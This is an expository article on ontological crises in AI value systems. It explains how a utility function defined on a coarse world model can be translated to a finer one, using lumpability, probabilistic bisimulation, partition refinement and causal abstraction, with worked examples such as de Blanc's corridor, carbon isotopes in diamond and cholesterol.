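# Non-unique coarse-grainings: mapping a detailed world model onto a coarser one when values are at stake

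## Translating a utility function from a coarse model to a finer one

A utility function assigns a number to each possible state of the world, as described by some model, and an agent that maximizes utility picks the actions it expects to lead to states with high numbers. If the agent switches to a more detailed model, the old function has no values for the new states, so the agent or its designer has to decide which of them count as the things the agent valued before. Grouping detailed states under less detailed descriptions is called coarse-graining, and usually several coarse-grainings fit the old model equally well. If they assign different values to a state, the agent's actions can depend on which one it uses.

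De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, named this situation an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean the model with which an agent predicts and evaluates the results of its actions. Pärnpuu's philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), credits de Blanc with the first definition of the problem and divides it into several kinds. In one kind, a change of granularity, the model becomes more detailed but still describes the same environment, as when a chemist stops treating water as molecules and starts treating it as hydrogen and oxygen atoms. An agent could avoid the crisis by valuing only its own sense data, whose format stays the same. De Blanc objects that the people who build an agent care about its effects on the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects.

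### Diamond and the isotopes of carbon

The usual example is an agent that wants to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The Arbital article *Ontology identification problem* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the agent learned its physics from people who didn't know about nuclei. Its model represents a carbon atom as an object of type 6 with no parts, and its utility function counts the type 6 objects bonded to exactly four others of the same type. When the agent later learns about protons and neutrons, its new model contains no objects of type 6.

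The common-sense response is to conclude that a carbon atom was always an atom with six protons in its nucleus, and to count those. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and reports that nobody has a candidate formula for it, although De Blanc had proposed one for small finite models. The page also considers what might happen to an agent that cannot take this step because it can only entertain hypotheses in which atoms are basic. The simplest such hypothesis that fits the quantum experiments is probably that an enormous computer, itself made of basic atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamond in the universe outside the computer, though it is unclear what it would actually do.

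The *fine model* is the more detailed model that the agent has newly adopted, and its states are *microstates*. The *coarse model* is the less detailed one, and the old utility function U is defined on its states. A *coarse-graining map* φ assigns each microstate x a coarse state φ(x), and all the microstates assigned to the same coarse state form a *cell*. Applying U to φ(x) gives the *induced utility* U(φ(x)), which is defined for every microstate. A map may instead assign a microstate a probability distribution over coarse states, in which case the induced utility is the average of U under that distribution.

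The six-proton reading of "carbon" is one such map. It ignores neutrons, so two microstates that differ only in their neutrons fall in the same cell. Other maps could distinguish between isotopes. Almost 99 percent of natural carbon is carbon-12, with six neutrons, and about 1 percent is carbon-13, with seven. Carbon-14, with eight, occurs only in traces and decays into nitrogen with a half-life of about 5,700 years. *Ontology identification*, a LessWrong tutorial on the same problem, asks whether carbon-14 counts as carbon in a valuable diamond, and answers that this depends on the utility function. (It also wrongly calls carbon-14 the second most common isotope.) Another LessWrong page stipulates that any number of neutrons is allowed.

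Whether only carbon-12 qualifies as carbon makes a practical difference. If so, an atom contributes to the total only when it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12. In a stone of natural carbon with its isotopes mixed at random, this happens with probability 0.989⁵, or about 0.95. The agent therefore finds about 5 percent less diamond in the stone than it would under the six-proton reading, and it gains a reason to spend energy separating isotopes.

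The agent's old beliefs about carbon help a little in choosing a map. A map that excludes carbon-13 must send those atoms to some other type in the coarse model, and no other type forms the bonds that carbon forms. The six-proton map has a smaller defect if atoms in the coarse model last forever, because a few of the atoms it counts as carbon will one day turn into nitrogen. On fit alone, the six-proton map does best. But the agent might still care about the difference between the isotopes once it knows of it, and its old physics gives no information about that.

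Arbital draws the same conclusion from a case with more at stake. People who value persons, and who then learn that minds consist of parts, have to decide how much they care about chimpanzees, which have some of the parts and lack others. Any definition of "person" in terms of brain regions and cognitive abilities implies an answer about chimpanzees, whether or not its author considered them. The page suggests that a formal part of the problem may be separable from these edge cases, namely how an agent would rebind "carbon" if carbon-12 were the only isotope.

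### De Blanc's corridor

De Blanc worked on roughly that formal part, using models small enough to write out in full. Each model has a finite set of hidden states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and the current state determines the probabilities of what the agent observes.

In his example, the agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and a move against an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions.

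With an ideal map from the five new positions to the four old ones, translating a position and then predicting would give the same result as predicting and then translating, for every action and every observation, but no such map exists.

1. Only the left end looks like the left end, so φ(1) = 1.
2. Each step right in the new corridor must match a step right in the old one, so φ(2) = 2, φ(3) = 3 and φ(4) = 4.
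3. At new position 4 the agent sees neither end, but at old position 4 it sees the right end, which is a contradiction.

Probabilities do not help, because the same steps fix each value with certainty. Ignoring the observations does not help either. In each model, position 1 is the only place where a move left changes nothing, so the chain in step 2 still holds. A step left from new position 5 then leads to new position 4, which translates to old position 4, but the old model predicts old position 3.

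De Blanc therefore looked for the map that comes closest. He set three requirements. The map should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical except for the names, the map should be an isomorphism. If they are nearly isomorphic, the map should be nearly an isomorphism. To measure nearness, he added a second map from old positions to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ even though it may not be a true inverse.

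De Blanc's criterion tests both actions and observations. For each action, one translates a new position into the old model, uses the old model to predict the result, translates the prediction back and compares it with the new model's direct prediction. The same test is run in the other direction. For observations, the old model's prediction at φ(x) should be close to the new model's prediction at x, and the reverse should hold for φ⁻¹. (The printed formula has an extra factor in the observation terms, and its matrices do not fit together. This description follows De Blanc's prose.) The criterion measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. Every move in the corridor has one certain result, so the divergence reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability that the translated prediction gives to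 that result, and it is infinite if that probability is zero.

A hill-climbing program, started from random values, found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves, though some other map may be better. The best map from 10 runs sends new positions 1 and 2 to old positions 1 and 2, and new positions 4 and 5 to old positions 3 and 4. It divides the middle position between old positions 2 and 3, with weights of 0.503 and 0.496.

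The penalty is why the map divides the middle position between old positions 2 and 3. A step left from the middle leads to new position 2. If the map placed the middle wholly at old position 2, the old model would predict the left end. The second map would translate that back to the new model's left end, so the true result would get almost no probability. With half of the weight on old position 3, the true result gets about 0.35. The same reasoning applies to a step right.

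De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting position. This is a fair description for the ends but overstates the result for the middle, since an agent that starts in the middle returns there with a probability of only 0.276. Ten runs also do not show that this is the best possible map. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models, and srconstantin (2015), in *What's a good ontology?*, calls the paper a preliminary attempt that leaves much work to be done on robustness to changes in a model.

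The corridor looks the same from both ends, and de Blanc's criterion adds up the errors for left and right moves alike, so any map and its mirror image get the same score. If the middle must go wholly to one old position, the criterion cannot determine whether that should be old position 2 or 3, even with unlimited computing power.

### Harmless and value-relevant non-uniqueness

How the map divides the middle doesn't matter for de Blanc's agent, because it values only the right end. The induced utility is 1 at new position 5 and 0 everywhere else. If the agent instead valued old position 3, the induced utilities would depend directly on that division, and under de Blanc's map they would be 0.496 at new position 3 and 1 at new position 4.

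Non-uniqueness is *harmless* for a utility function when all the maps that have not been ruled out induce the same utilities, apart from differences in zero point and unit, which do not affect choices. It is *value-relevant* when the utilities induced by two of these maps rank some pair of prospects differently.

A cruder test than de Blanc's shows this. There are 1,024 ways to assign an old position to each of the five new ones. The test checks each assignment against the ten possible moves (two from each new position) and the five observations. Four assignments tie for the fewest errors, with two each, and each of the four merges one pair of neighbouring positions. The table lists them alongside de Blanc's map.

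| Map | Errors in moves | Errors in observations | Utility of new positions 1 to 5 if the old right end is worth 1 | Utility of new positions 1 to 5 if old position 3 is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Merges 2 and 3 | 2 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Merges 3 and 4 | 2 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Merges 4 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
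| De Blanc's best run | not comparable | not comparable | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0 |

If the value is at old position 3, the maps in the second and fourth rows send the agent to different places, because one makes new position 4 the only good position and the other makes it worthless.

If the agent requires a map with no errors in observations, only the mergers of 2 with 3 and of 3 with 4 remain. Both give new position 4 the top value, so the choice between them doesn't matter if the agent can simply walk there. It does matter if the agent must choose between staying at new position 3 and taking a gamble with a 70 percent chance of new position 4 and a 30 percent chance of an end. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.7 under either merger, while staying is worth 0 if 2 and 3 are merged and 1 if 3 and 4 are merged.

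Some standards do not preserve even the original goal. Merging positions 4 and 5 gives full value to a position one step short of the right end. De Blanc mentions this answer as one that stretches plausibility a bit, on the ground that the corridor is longer than the agent expected. The answer is ruled out if the right end is the place that looks like the right end, but an agent that identified the place by counting steps from the left would judge the answer differently.

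The weight of 0.496 is a compromise between two translations, although it has the form of a probability. There is no hidden fact about whether the middle of the new corridor "really" is old position 3, so no observation could move the weight towards 0 or 1. Arbital recommends that an agent ask its programmers about such ambiguities rather than optimize for a mixture.

### Three separate choices and the number of candidates

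Translating a utility function involves three choices that are easily confused but can vary independently. The first is which coarse model to use. De Blanc's agent has only one, but an agent may have several models at different levels of detail, and then someone must decide whether its values attach to atoms, crystals or gemstones. The second is how to map the finer model onto the coarse one, which the corridor illustrates. The third is how to assign values within a cell. Induced utility gives every microstate in a cell the same value, but an agent that has learned of isotopes could keep the six-proton map and still prefer diamonds of pure carbon-12. An agent that doesn't classify carbon-13 as carbon may behave identically to one that does but gives it no value, so behaviour alone may not reveal which of these choices an agent made.

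The number of possible coarse-grainings grows very fast with the number of microstates. If the coarse model is still open, every partition of the microstates into cells is a candidate, and the Bell numbers count these partitions. NIST's *Set Partitions*, a reference table, gives 15 partitions for 4 states, 4,140 for 8 and 115,975 for 10. OEIS's *Bell or exponential numbers* gives about 52 trillion for 20. Fixing the coarse model in advance reduces the number of eligible partitions, but their cells must then be matched to the coarse model's states. Five positions have 52 partitions, of which only 10 have four cells. There are 24 ways to match the cells of each of those 10 to the four old positions, which makes 240 maps that use every old position.

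Checking every partition is practical only for small systems, as *A method for inferring hierarchical dynamics in stochastic processes* points out. The paper's algorithm starts from the coarsest partitions and uses the failures to rule out whole families of finer ones without checking them. Probabilistic maps form a continuum, so a program cannot list them all. De Blanc's program instead used hill climbing from random starting points, and its result depended on the starting point.

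## Exact maps between the dynamics of two models

Most of the maps in such a count are useless to the agent, because the coarse model makes false predictions when the agent uses them. The ideal is an *exact map*, for which mapping and then predicting gives the same result as predicting and then mapping. No exact map exists in de Blanc's corridor example, but other pairs of models have several, and these can differ on which microstates are good.

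### Lumpability and bisimulation

The condition comes from the theory of Markov chains, which are processes in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. If an observer groups the states of a chain into cells and records only the current cell, the record may not be a Markov chain. *Finite Markov Chains* (Kemeny and Snell, 1976) includes an exercise about the weather in the Land of Oz, where every day is rainy, nice or snowy. Rainy and snowy days each have a 1/4 chance of being followed by a nice day, so merging rain and snow into "not nice" leaves a two-state Markov chain.

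Merging rain with nice weather doesn't work. Snow follows a rainy day with probability 1/4 and a nice day with probability 1/2, but the merged record doesn't show which kind of day it was. Earlier days give evidence about that, so they affect the chance of snow. That chance is 3/8 after a snowy day followed by one day without snow, and 3/10 after a snowy day followed by two days without snow.

Kemeny and Snell proved a general rule, which Atay, Banisch and colleagues restate in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016). A chain is *lumpable* for a given partition if and only if, for every pair of cells A and B, all the states in A have the same total probability of moving into B. These shared probabilities are the transition probabilities of the coarse chain. The full name of the property is *strong lumpability*, because the coarse process is then a Markov chain whatever the initial distribution,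 as *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) explains. Weak lumpability, which *State symmetries in matrices and vectors on finite state spaces* also defines, requires only that some initial distribution works. An agent that might find itself in any microstate needs the strong property. (Confusingly, "exact lumpability" is the name of a different condition, which concerns the probabilities of entering a state.)

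If the fine model moves each microstate x to f(x), and the coarse model moves each coarse state c to g(c), then φ is exact when

φ(f(x)) = g(φ(x)) for every microstate x.

If the transitions are probabilistic, let P and Q be the transition matrices of the fine and coarse models. Let V be the matrix of probabilities that φ assigns, with a row for each microstate and a column for each coarse state. The condition becomes PV = VQ. If the agent has several actions, each action has its own P and Q, and the same V must satisfy the equation for all of them.

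Symmetry is a common source of exact maps. In the Ehrenfest model, N numbered balls lie in two urns, and at each step a randomly chosen ball moves to the other urn. There are 2ᴺ arrangements. The number k of balls in the left urn follows a Markov chain by itself, because k falls by one with probability k/N from every arrangement with that count and otherwise rises by one. Renumbering the balls doesn't affect the dynamics, and it can turn any arrangement into any other with the same k. Atay and colleagues give a general theorem that derives lumpability from symmetries of this kind.

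Computer scientists use the same condition to decide when two systems behave alike. Larsen and Skou (1989), in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)*, introduced *probabilistic bisimulation*, an equivalence relation on states. Under each action, equivalent states must have the same total probability of moving into any given equivalence class. With a single action this is lumpability, and the classes are the cells. Many authors also label each state with what holds or what an observer sees there, and require equivalent states to have the same label.

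To compare two models, one puts all their states into a single set and looks for a bisimulation on it. An exact map makes each microstate bisimilar to the coarse state it maps to. Blute, Desharnais and colleagues (1997), in *Bisimulation for Labelled Markov Processes*, report Larsen and Skou's result that two processes are bisimilar exactly when they agree on the results of all tests. They also observe that a system in which every action is always available is bisimilar to a system with only one state. This holds when states have no labels, so a bisimulation preserves only the differences that someone has already chosen to treat as relevant.

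### Five microstates and two exact maps

A small example shows how an exact map can fail to be unique. The coarse model has two states, 0 and 1, and alternates between them. The agent assigns utility 0 to state 0 and utility 1 to state 1. The agent then adopts a fine model with five microstates. Microstates 1 and 2 alternate, microstates 3 and 4 alternate, and microstate 5 leads to microstate 3. So far the agent has only been in microstates 1 and 2, and its past observations identify them as coarse states 0 and 1 respectively.

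Microstates 3 and 4 lead to each other, so an exact map must send them to different coarse states. Microstate 5 also leads to 3, so the map must send it to the same coarse state as 4. Of the 32 ways to assign a coarse state to each microstate, 8 fit the past observations, and only 2 of these are exact.

| | Microstate 1 | Microstate 2 | Microstate 3 | Microstate 4 | Microstate 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
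| Next microstate | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Coarse state under map A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Coarse state under map B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are also the induced utilities, and they differ for every newly discovered microstate. If the agent must spend the next moment in one of these three microstates, it will pick 4 or 5 under map A and 3 under map B. The difference is harmless only for special goals, such as that of an agent that cares only about its long-run average utility, which is 1/2 from every starting point under either map.

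Allowing probabilistic maps makes the problem worse, because every weighted mixture of A and B also satisfies PV = VQ. An equal mixture gives all three new microstates a utility of 1/2.

No symmetry of the fine model exchanges maps A and B, unlike in the corridor, where mirror symmetry produced the tie over the middle position. A symmetry here is a renumbering of the microstates that preserves every transition. Microstate 5 is the only one that nothing leads to, so any symmetry must leave it in place, and therefore 3 and 4 as well. It can only exchange 1 and 2, which doesn't affect the microstates on which the maps disagree. Exchanging coarse states 0 and 1 at the same time would turn one map into the other, but the agent's observations and values distinguish those two states. The agent therefore can't treat the choice between the maps as a matter of naming.

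Adding an action can settle the choice of map. Suppose the agent also has a button that, in the fine model, moves microstate 1 to 3 and microstate 2 to 4, and leaves the other microstates in place. In the coarse model, pressing it changes nothing. An exact map must now send 3 to the same coarse state as 1, and 4 to the same coarse state as 2. Map A does this, but Map B fails because pressing the button in microstate 1 would change the coarse state from 0 to 1. The mixtures fail for the same reason.

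Every action for which the coarse model makes a prediction adds equations that a map must satisfy, so it can eliminate some or all of the rival maps but cannot create new ones. No map would remain if a lever moved microstates 1 and 2 to 3 and the coarse model predicted that the lever changed nothing, because microstate 3 would have to map to both 0 and 1.

The argument for map A is only as reliable as the coarse model's prediction about the button. If the agent had tested the button in microstate 1 or 2, it would already have visited microstate 3 or 4 without noticing any change, so those microstates would not be entirely new to it. If it has never pressed the button, then whether microstate 3 is good depends on an untested prediction of a model the agent has just replaced.

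### Partition refinement

Exactness does single out one coarse-graining once a starting partition of the microstates is given. Among the lumpable partitions that refine the starting partition, meaning those whose cells each lie inside one of its cells, one is coarser than all the others. To see why, take two lumpable refinements and merge all the cells that overlap, directly or through a chain of overlaps. The result still refines the starting partition, and a lemma in *On Coinductive Equivalences for Higher-Order Probabilistic Functional Programs (Long Version)* (2013) implies that it is also lumpable.

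The partition refinement algorithm finds this coarsest partition. It picks a cell whose members have different probabilities of moving into some cell, splits it into groups with equal probabilities, and repeats until no such cell remains. Dean, Givan and Leach (2013), in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, note that the order of the splits does not affect the result. Refinement is much faster than checking every partition. Its running time is at most proportional to (m + n) log n for n states and m transitions, according to *Efficient and Modular Coalgebraic Partition Refinement* (2018).

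Suppose that, in the five-state model without the button, only microstate 4 has value.

1. The starting partition is {4} and {1, 2, 3, 5}.
2. Microstate 3 leads to 4, while 1, 2 and 5 do not. The partition becomes {1, 2, 5}, {3} and {4}.
3. Microstate 5 leads to 3, while 1 and 2 do not. The partition becomes {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5}.
4. Microstates 1 and 2 lead to each other, so the algorithm stops.

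The agent needs the four cells to predict when it will reach microstate 4. It gets there in one step from 3, in two steps from 5, and never from 1 or 2.

This doesn't solve the agent's translation problem, because the starting partition presupposes the values of the microstates. Dean and colleagues start by grouping states with equal rewards, and so does an example in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011). This suits a planner that knows the reward in every microstate and wants a smaller model with the same optimal policy. But the agent in an ontological crisis has values for the coarse states and is trying to find them for the microstates.

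If the agent guesses the values, the algorithm cannot correct the guess. Under map A the starting partition is {1, 3} and {2, 4, 5}. Each cell leads entirely into the other, so the algorithm stops at once and returns map A's cells. Under map B the starting partition is {1, 4, 5} and {2, 3}, and the algorithm also stops at once. A preference for coarser partitions can't decide between the two, since both have two cells.

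The agent could instead start from its observations, putting microstate 1 in one cell, microstate 2 in another, and the three microstates it has never seen in a third. This partition is already lumpable, so refinement leaves those three together in a cell that matches neither coarse state. If the fine model also predicted that microstate 3 would look like coarse state 0, the agent could infer map A, but it could do that without refinement.

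### Approximate lumping

In practice an agent will rarely find exact equality. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* that an infinitesimal change in a transition probability can make two bisimilar states non-bisimilar, so an agent that estimates probabilities from data will need some tolerance for differences. Dean and colleagues allow states in the same cell to differ by up to ε in their rewards and in their probabilities of moving into each cell.

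With a tolerance, the best partition is no longer unique. Suppose three microstates move into some cell with probabilities 0.500, 0.508 and 0.516, and the tolerance ε is 0.01. The second can share a cell with either of the others, but the first and third differ by too much for all three to be together. Dean and colleagues give a similar example and note that either grouping may turn out to be better, depending on how other cells split later. Their algorithm chooses arbitrarily, and the order of the splits now affects the result. One can search for the smallest partition, but deciding whether one below a given size exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

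The choice of coarse-graining can matter a great deal for values even if it hardly matters for predictions. Suppose one coarse state has utility 1 and transition probability 0.500, and another has utility 0 and transition probability 0.516. A microstate with transition probability 0.508 differs from each by only 0.008, but it gets a utility of 1 or 0 depending on which coarse state the agent assigns it to.

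Instead of grouping states into cells, the agent could list which pairs of states are within the tolerance. One standard relation of this kind is ε-bisimulation. Spork and colleagues explain that there is always a unique largest ε-bisimulation, but it need not be transitive. In their example, each state in a chain is within 1/n of the next, yet the first state never moves to a certain target and the last always does. A non-transitive relation can't define a coarse-graining map, because a map has to put each state in one cell. If the relation must be transitive, there may no longer be a unique largest one.

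A tolerance can also allow a map that the exact condition rules out. Suppose the button in the five-state example works only 1 percent of the time and otherwise does nothing. Map A is still the only exact map, but map B's prediction for a single press is now wrong by only 0.01, which is within the tolerance if ε is 0.01.

Map B's error grows with repeated use. If the agent starts in microstate 1 and presses the button 100 times, it ends up in microstate 3 with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. Map B translates this into a probability of about 0.63 for coarse state 1, but the coarse model predicts state 0 with certainty. Spork and colleagues cite a theorem that limits this discrepancy over k steps to 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, and this case reaches the limit. An agent that compares the models over long sequences of actions can therefore reject map B even though each step is within the tolerance.

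The result also depends on which states the agent checks for errors. Atay and colleagues propose measuring the largest gap between the two sides of the exactness equation over a chosen set of states. Without the button, if that set contains only microstates 1 and 2, all eight maps that fit the past observations have a gap of zero, so good predictions in familiar states don't constrain how the agent classifies the new ones.

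Some methods treat small differences as errors in the model. Kiefer and Tang (2021), in *Approximate Bisimulation Minimisation*, group states that would be exactly bisimilar after a slight change in the transition probabilities. In their experiments, this recovered the grouping of the original, undisturbed system. This is reasonable if the differences are noise, but a mistake if the button really does work 1 percent of the time.

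*Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains* (2026) offers a stricter standard for cases where we know which transitions are possible but are unsure of their probabilities. Its universal version accepts only equivalences that hold however those probabilities vary. This rules out map B if the button has any chance of working. Without the button, it allows both maps, because every transition in the fine model is certain and so there are no probabilities to vary.

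## Exact transformations in causal abstraction

In the five-state example, the button eliminated map B because it moved the system in a way the system never moved by itself. Causal models extend this test to every variable that someone could set from outside. A *structural causal model* has a set of variables, an equation that computes each variable from other variables and a noise term, and a probability distribution over the noise. An *intervention* replaces one or more equations with constants and leaves the others unchanged. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) uses the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. The room is light if either bulb is on or daylight comes in. Removing a bulb replaces its equation with "off", but the equation for the light in the room stays the same.

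To compare a fine causal model with a coarse one, Rubenstein and colleagues use two maps. The map τ sends each fine state to a coarse state, so it plays the role of φ. The map ω sends each allowed intervention on the fine model to an intervention on the coarse model. The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the fine one if, for every allowed intervention i,

τ(distribution of fine states under i) = distribution of coarse states under ω(i).

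In an exact transformation, intervening in the fine model and then mapping the outcome to the coarse model must give the same result as mapping the intervention and then performing it in the coarse model. (Lumpability is the same requirement applied to the passage of time instead of interventions.) Every intervention in the coarse model must also correspond to at least one in the fine model.

The map ω must also preserve order: if one intervention extends another, its translation must extend the other's translation. For example, suppose the coarse model keeps only the sum of X₁ and X₂, and X₁ is always 1 unless someone changes it. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting X₁ to 0 as well makes the sum 0. The second intervention extends the first in the fine model, but in the coarse model "set the sum to 0" replaces "set the sum to 1" instead of extending it.

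Whether a coarse model is exact depends on which interventions are allowed. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes an election with 99 voters in three groups, where a campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. The coarse model keeps the advertisements, the number of votes in each group, and the winner. It is exact if the only interventions are on the advertisements. Setting a single voter's vote has no obvious counterpart in the coarse model, because the group's total would still vary with the other votes. Rubenstein and colleagues warn that their examples would also stop being exact if they allowed more interventions.

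A scientist can leave out interventions that nobody will perform, but an agent that has just learned about individual voters can now consider bribing one of them.

### Total cholesterol

Rubenstein and colleagues illustrate the failure of exactness with a case from Spirtes and Scheines (2004). Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but some diet experiments found that raising it raised the risk, while others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol. Rubenstein and colleagues report a consensus that LDL raises the risk and HDL lowers it.

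Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 2 × LDL − HDL. A person with an LDL level of 150 and an HDL level of 50 has a total of 200 and a risk of 250. A person with 100 of each also has a total of 200, but a risk of 100. Setting the total to 200 therefore has no definite effect on the risk, so no coarse model with only the total and the risk can be exact if both ways of setting the total are allowed.

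The coarse variable doesn't determine the risk of heart disease, even though nobody disputes the map, which just adds two numbers. If an agent values a low total because it expects that to prevent heart disease, it might cut the first person's HDL from 50 to 20. The total would fall from 200 to 170, but the risk would rise from 250 to 280.

One repair is to keep LDL and HDL as separate variables. Another is to regroup the microstates by 2 × LDL − HDL, which does have a definite effect on the risk. But this variable is not total cholesterol, so a utility function defined on the total does not apply to it.

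Another repair is to restrict the interventions. If every allowed intervention sets HDL to 50 and varies LDL, the risk is 2 × total − 150, and the coarse model is exact. If every allowed intervention instead sets LDL to 100 and varies HDL, the risk is 300 − total, which is also an exact coarse model. Raising the total is harmful in the first model and beneficial in the second, which would explain why the experiments disagreed.

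The last repair is to fix a probability distribution inside each cell. Suppose setting the total to 200 produces the 150/50 composition with probability 0.6 and the 100/100 composition with probability 0.4. The expected risk is then 0.6 × 250 + 0.4 × 100 = 190. This repair goes beyond the definition of Rubenstein and colleagues, whose interventions set variables to definite values. It also makes the effect of the total depend on who chooses the diets, because a different mixture of diets would give a different expected risk.

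In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2024) consider a study of body mass index that replaces the carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish with its calories. By their formula, 90 grams of carbohydrate and 40 grams of fat both count as 360 calories. Merging these two amounts is safe only if they have the same effect on body mass index. They distinguish between choosing which variables to cluster and choosing which of their values to merge, so one could accept clustering the three nutrients and still reject calories as the way to merge their values.

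### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern argue that exact transformation is too permissive because any two causal models, however unrelated, can be made exact transformations of each other. If the only allowed intervention is doing nothing, and each model has a noise distribution that puts all the probability on one outcome, then a map τ that sends every state of one model to the only outcome of the other satisfies the definition. Such a map exists in both directions.

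They therefore define a *uniform transformation*, which requires that for every noise distribution in the fine model, some noise distribution in the coarse model makes the transformation exact. This excludes the unrelated models, but ω still leaves a loophole. Suppose X₁ causes X₂ in one model, so that the two are always equal, while in another model they are independent. The only allowed interventions set X₁ in the first model and set both variables to the same value in the second. Either way, both variables take the chosen value, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though X₁ causes X₂ only in the first. Here τ leaves every state unchanged, but ω maps "set X₁" to "set X₁ and X₂".

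The loophole exists because ω is chosen separately from τ, as *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) also notes. Beckers and Halpern close it with *τ-abstraction*, which derives ω from τ. The map τ sends all the fine states compatible with an intervention to a set of coarse states. If that set is exactly the one compatible with some coarse intervention, ω maps the fine intervention to that coarse intervention. Otherwise the fine intervention has no translation. In the cholesterol case, setting LDL to 150 and HDL to 50 must translate to "set the total to 200", and so must setting both to 100. These two interventions affect the risk differently, so τ-abstraction rules out the coarse model unless one of them is forbidden.

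A τ-abstraction must also map at least one microstate to every coarse state. Without this condition, the supposedly coarse model could include a variable that never changes in practice but would make all the other variables behave differently if it did. The model would then describe possibilities that the fine model lacks.

*Strong abstraction* removes the modeller's freedom to choose the interventions by including every fine intervention that τ can translate. These must cover every coarse intervention. Beckers and Halpern show how demanding this is with an object that has a velocity, a height and a mass in the fine model, but only a kinetic and a potential energy in the coarse one. Setting the mass alone is compatible with any pair of energies, because the velocity and height could still take any value, so the rule for ω translates it to doing nothing. But doubling the mass of a particular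 object doubles both energies, so the coarse model is not a strong abstraction. It is a τ-abstraction if the allowed interventions always set velocity, height and mass together.

A coarse model can also fail because its variables constrain each other. For example, a model might record the number of black pixels in the upper half of a picture and the number in the left half. The halves overlap, so setting one count can limit the values the other can take.

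The strictest definition, *constructive abstraction*, matches the common practice of clustering many small variables into one large one. It adds to strong abstraction the condition that the fine variables fall into separate groups. Each group determines one coarse variable, and a further group may contain variables that the map ignores. The energy model fails this condition as well, since mass contributes to both energies. An averaging example from Rubenstein and colleagues passes. It has n causes and m effects, related linearly, and each cause has the same total influence a on the effects. The average effect is then an/m times the average cause, plus noise. (Rubenstein and colleagues print the factor as a/m, but Beckers and Halpern give the correct one.)

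These definitions exclude sham abstractions, but more than one genuine abstraction can remain. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no criterion for choosing among exact transformations, and the definition of constructive abstraction doesn't supply one. Suppose the coarse model has one switch that controls one lamp, and the fine model has two switches, each with its own lamp. The coarse pair can correspond to either fine pair, with the other ignored, and both maps are constructive abstractions. An agent that values the coarse lamp being on will care about lamp 1 under one map and lamp 2 under the other. Adding a fan that only the second switch controls makes the two pairs different, but both maps are still constructive abstractions because they may ignore the fan.

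Two more maps swap "on" and "off" for both the switch and the lamp. They preserve the rule that the lamp matches the switch, so the causal structure doesn't exclude them. The agent needs its observations to tell which state of the lamp is good.

### Two circuits and a reversible change of variables

A map can also change what counts as a variable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the relation between the objects (same or different) is the same in both pairs. Two circuits solve it, both built from XNOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. The inputs A₁ and A₂ describe the first pair, and A₃ and A₄ the second.

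| | Circuit M | Circuit M* |
|---|---|---|
| First intermediate variable | B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂ | D₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂ |
| Second intermediate variable | B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄ | D₂ = 1 if both pairs match or neither does, computed directly from all four inputs |
| Output | C = 1 if B₁ = B₂ | C = D₂ |

The circuits give the same output for every input, but they respond differently to interventions. Flipping B₁ in M flips the output, while flipping D₁ in M* changes nothing else because the output doesn't depend on D₁.

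Nevertheless, a reversible translation turns M* into M. It keeps the inputs, the output and D₁ as they are, and replaces D₂ with a new variable that is 1 when D₁ = D₂. In normal operation the new variable always equals B₂. Grouping variables could not achieve this, since D₁ contributes to both B₁ and B₂. The price is that simple interventions on M become complicated operations on M*. To set B₁ to 1, one must set D₁ to 1 and also replace the equation for D₂ with one that tests only whether A₃ = A₄. (The paper presents these replacements as setting B₁ to 0, but they set it to 1.)

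Whether M* implements M therefore depends on which translations and operations a theory allows. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers who trained a neural network on this task could not match M to groups of its neurons, but found a match after rotating the activation space of a hidden layer. Banning all translations would miss structure that seems to be there. But without any restrictions, almost any algorithm provably fits almost any network that solves the task.

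Geiger and colleagues are inclined to count every such case as an implementation, but not as a good explanation. They want an explanation to predict behaviour on new inputs. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by using M, the child should also manage it with arrows that point up or down. This is a reason to prefer maps that keep working beyond the cases used to find them, although more than one map may do so.

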